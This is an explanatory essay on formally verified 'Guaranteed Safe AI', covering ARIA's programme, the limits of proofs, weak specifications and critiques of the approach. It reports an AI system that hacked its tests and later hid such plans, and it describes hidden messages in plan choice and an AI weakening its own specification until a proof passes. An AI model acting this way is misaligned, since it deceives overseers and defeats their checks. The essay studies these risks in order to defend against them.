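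Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, is now building open-source verification tools and applying them first to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, £22 million of its £59 million budget goes to eight cybersecurity projects. The change moves the programme towards properties that are easier to specify, but ARIA doesn't give the difficulty of writing specifications as a reason for it, so it isn't evidence that the original plan would have failed because of that difficulty.

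### What a proof bounds

A system can do harm by violating its specification or while satisfying it. The probability of harm is therefore limited by a sum:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation) + P(harm without a violation)

A proof can reduce only the probability that the system violates its specification, not the probability that it satisfies the specification and still does harm. Suppose a proof shows that the first probability is at most one in a million, and the second is one in a hundred. The probability of harm is then at most 0.010001. Proving that the system never violates its specification would lower this bound only to 0.01, while a better specification that halved the second probability would lower it to about 0.005.

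A proof that a system satisfies its specification applies to a model of the world, so whether the system satisfies it in reality also depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability is 99.6% for an hour but only 91.7% for a day.

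People have to estimate the second term from other evidence. ARIA plans to do this by attacking its own verified systems. Its call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a list of expected attacks may omit real ones. In each eight-week cycle, the project teams therefore build and verify software for six weeks, and an independent team spends the next week trying to break it. A successful attack on code with a valid proof would reveal a gap in the specification or a false assumption. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a later attacker may be better.

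### How optimisation exposes a weak specification

The second term can also grow as a system becomes more capable, even if the specification stays the same. Suppose a specification permits 1,000 plans for a task, of which 5 are harmful. A system that chooses a permitted plan at random does harm 0.5% of the time. But suppose the harmful plans score higher on the task than all the others, and the system compares several randomly chosen permitted plans and takes the best. It then does harm whenever the plans it compares include at least one of the five.

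| Permitted plans compared | Probability of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 500 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Every plan in the table satisfies the specification, so the verifier approves all of them. Testing a weak planner would also give a misleading estimate for a stronger one.

The result depends on how harm and score are related. If they were unrelated, the highest-scoring plan would be harmful 0.5% of the time no matter how many plans the system compared. If harmful plans scored badly, better planning would make the system safer. But harmful plans can easily score well when a specification omits a precaution that takes time or money. A warehouse robot makes more deliveries if it doesn't slow down at the end of an aisle, and the aisle formula G(p → s) doesn't require it to slow down there.

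Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI system optimises for it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, describes a real case in which an AI system wrote "let's hack" and then found programs that passed the tests of its work without solving the intended problems. After its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. No formal proof was involved, but the tests served as a specification that was too weak, and the system searched for ways to exploit it.

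The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues partly addresses specification errors by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. But the system usually also has a task. If it gets a higher score for faster deliveries, it still has a reason to look for the fastest plan that the specification permits.

A system with bad intentions could also hide a message in its choice of plan. Choosing one of 1,000 plans can convey about 10 bits of information. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests requiring a proof that the system's answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for a problem with a single solution, but most planning tasks have many. It also wouldn't help if the specification were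 faulty and the only answer it permitted was harmful.

### Whether anyone can define harm

Ammann wrote that reply to answer several critics, mainly Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. One of the objections is that nobody can capture an idea as complex as harm in a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues do offer a formal definition, based on a *causal model*, which is a set of equations describing how some events bring about others. The model must also give each outcome a *utility* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best outcome, and set a *default utility* for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it meets two conditions:

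- the outcome has a lower utility than the default;
- a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical agent has to treat a patient whose outcome without treatment would have a utility of 0.2. Drug A gives 0.6 and drug B gives 0.9, and the agent chooses drug A. If the default is the result of doing nothing, the agent has caused no harm, because 0.6 is above 0.2. If the default is the result of good current practice, say 0.8, the choice counts as harm, because 0.6 is below 0.8 and drug B would have been better. The definition is exact in both cases, but the answer depends on which default someone chooses.

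The definition also needs a list of alternatives. If drug B is missing from the causal model, the agent's choice doesn't count as harm under either default. The definition also doesn't measure how severe a harm is, so with a default utility of 0.8, an outcome with a utility of 0.79 can count as harm just as a death does. When an action helps one patient and hurts another, someone must combine the two results into a single utility. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

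People will disagree about these numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. Song and colleagues consider disagreement about how AI should behave unsolvable in principle, but they point to voting and similar procedures as accepted ways to reach a decision. Such a procedure can make a specification legitimate, but voters may still approve a formula that doesn't mean what they think it does.

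Ammann answers that engineers can list the states a particular system must not enter, such as an overloaded power line, instead of defining harm in general. They can specify the system's performance separately. They can also pair an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier then has to show only that the backup could still return the system to safety, not that everything the advanced controller does is safe. This makes verification easier, but someone still has to specify what counts as safe for the backup. If the list of dangerous states omits one, the backup may steer the system into it.

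### The cost of caution

Another way around the problem is to write a specification that is deliberately stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications conservative and want them to be sufficient for safety, even if they forbid many safe actions. One of their examples, requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world, would also rule out most useful work.

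The choice of rule matters in DNA synthesis, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system for biochemical design should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does, and that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

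In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judgement of safety. Instead, a biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This specification is far more practical than "safe for humans", but it is not equivalent. It forbids a harmless new vaccine until the board adds it to the list. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will allow it and still meet the specification.

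Ammann suggests a rule that would reject a virus unless scientists could show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would rule out some useful gene therapies. The rule is also too weak, since a virus that destroyed crops could cause a famine without entering a human cell.

A specification strict enough to prevent manipulation could make an AI system much less useful. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a specification that would stop a system from exploiting human psychology. Another commenter read Ammann's reply as implying a limit on how many bits of information the system may send to people, and noted that nobody knows a safe limit. A limit of one bit per use would allow only a yes or a no, which would rule out even an honest one-sentence explanation.

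A stricter rule may not help much against a strong planner. Suppose a new rule removes four of the five harmful plans from the earlier example, along with 495 of the 995 harmless ones. A plan chosen at random would now be harmful 0.2% of the time instead of 0.5%. But if the remaining harmful plan has the highest score, a planner that compares all the plans still chooses it every time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody is sure which is right. Suppose a plan must satisfy three specifications, each with a 10% chance of missing a given hazard. All three miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the errors all come from the same misunderstanding. Requiring a plan to satisfy all three also rules out more good plans. If each specification wrongly forbids 20% of good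 plans, again independently, only about half of the good plans satisfy all three.

With a probability distribution over possible specifications, the verifier can block a plan that is too likely to violate the right one. This works only if the designers give the right specification enough weight. If they give it 0.1%, and the verifier accepts plans with up to a 1% chance of a violation, a plan that only the right specification forbids will pass.

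### The world model and the specification

Both critics mainly question the world model. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, because its supporters must now show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that the lander's software would run correctly, but not that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit.

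Ammann replies that a world model must be true but need not be precise. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. When people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can include everything they might do, and the proof must then hold for all of it. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a backup when the data contradict the model.

A model that allows for every possible behaviour may make every useful action look dangerous. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) warned in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that such a model of city traffic would probably produce so many false alarms that verification became useless. If the model assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car could satisfy the rule against collisions only by hardly moving.

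In another comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the hope for useful models of this kind "risible" and praised run-time monitoring, but argued that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That last argument is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues recommended combining such guarantees with monitoring, and choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs.

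Whether it is harder to specify safe behaviour or to predict what will happen depends on the system. Seshia and colleagues point out that it is hard to write a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but straightforward to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. For the car, then, the specification is easy, but predicting drivers and pedestrians is hard. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is difficult in both respects, because "harmful" is vague and whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but engineers would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

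Errors in the specification are also harder to notice than errors in the world model. When a world model predicts 40 degrees and the sensor shows 60, a monitor can raise an alarm. A missing requirement produces no conflict to detect. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI makes this worse, because the world model need only cover effects relevant to the safety specification. If a factory's specification omits water pollution, the model can leave out the river too, and the monitor will have no prediction to check when fish die.

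### Whether narrow domains are enough

Ammann concedes that the approach works best where the science is well understood, as in electrical grids and supply chains, and is not a promising way to make chatbots safe. But Ammann argues that many narrow uses could add up to broad protection. For instance, verified software and hardware would make it harder for criminals or an uncontrolled AI system to attack power and water supplies.

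Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do under such restrictions, and Ammann's reply gives no figure. The proposals therefore don't show how to ensure the safety of general assistants, the kind of AI that most people use.

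Tegmark and others hope that people can manage with AI tools that solve formal problems and have no goals of their own. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last, because someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer. Omohundro agrees that this is easy and sees it as a reason to put verified gatekeepers in front of dangerous equipment. A gatekeeper in a DNA synthesizer would work whether the request came from a tool, an agent or a person. But gatekeepers protect only the machines that have them, and only against orders that their specifications forbid.

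Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann agrees but considers the point irrelevant, because the verifier doesn't examine those numbers. This is a good answer for narrow uses, but a general system's safety would still depend on how well the specification covers everything the system can affect.

### Cheap proofs and short statements

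Until recently, the work needed to write proofs limited all these plans. ARIA estimates that verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took about 27 person-years. AI has since made much longer proofs possible. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

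The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, because several independent programs had checked them. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the result as an assumption. Unproved assumptions are a danger in any long proof. For example, the libcrux developers' default settings accepted whole modules without proof.

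People still had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. The communities put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains why this step needs human readers. About twenty lines state the main results, and no machine can check that they mean what mathematicians intend. The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which its value is 0) have a real part of 1/2, except the negative even numbers. Without that exception, the statement would be false. The release also includes results about related functions, limited to zeros whose real part is "greater than 0". Some of these functions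 have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" would have made those results false too.

Both of these mistakes make the statement too strong, and therefore false. A false statement has no correct proof, so failing to find one would give people a reason to recheck the statement. People would get no such warning if the statement were too weak. Suppose someone wrote that every zero with a real part above 1 has a real part of 1/2. The zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 1, so the statement is vacuously true and easy to prove. A computer would accept the proof, and only a reader could notice that the statement was not the Riemann hypothesis.

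Readers could check the real statement because it is short and mathematicians agree on the definition of every term in it. Only some safety requirements come close to this.

| Requirement | Possible formal statement | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A program doesn't corrupt memory | It never reads or writes outside the memory it may use | Whether the description of the processor is accurate |
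| Only authorised people can log in | Every login uses a valid credential | Whether the person using the credential is its owner |
| A synthesizer makes nothing dangerous | It makes only sequences on an approved list | Whether everything on the list is safe |
| A car doesn't hit anyone | It keeps a minimum distance from every object | Whether the distance is enough and the sensors detect everyone |
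| An assistant doesn't manipulate people | There is no agreed statement | What separates manipulation from honest persuasion |
| An AI system does no serious harm | No outcome falls below the default when a better one was possible | The utilities, the default, the alternatives and the causal model |

Memory safety is the requirement most like the Riemann hypothesis, because its meaning barely changes from one program to the next. Access rules are harder to specify than they look. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so this rule is weaker than what the owner wants. ARIA estimates that attacks through code alone, without phishing, deception or compromised suppliers, account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs about code would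 leave most of that cost.

Even if proofs took no effort, the last two requirements in the table would be no easier to state. Easier proofs would reduce the first term of the bound but not the second, so specification errors would account for more of the remaining risk. In Ammann's revised plan, too, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof becomes easier, so part of the programme is developing ways for people to write and audit them.

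Proofs that take little effort can also help engineers find specification errors. Engineers could routinely ask whether a hospital's access rules imply that no visitor can read a patient's record, and a counterexample would show them a gap in the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to suggest and criticise specifications. But people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, which is easier for patient records than for manipulation.

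Having the same AI system write both the specification and the proof creates a new danger. If a proof attempt fails, the system can weaken the specification and try again, and because each attempt takes little effort, it can easily repeat this until a proof passes. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, and Ammann argues against fully automating the world model for a similar reason. The Lean community's separate file defends well against this danger because the prover can't change the statement. But this defence requires a trusted statement to compare with, and nobody has written one for manipulation or serious harm that people agree on.
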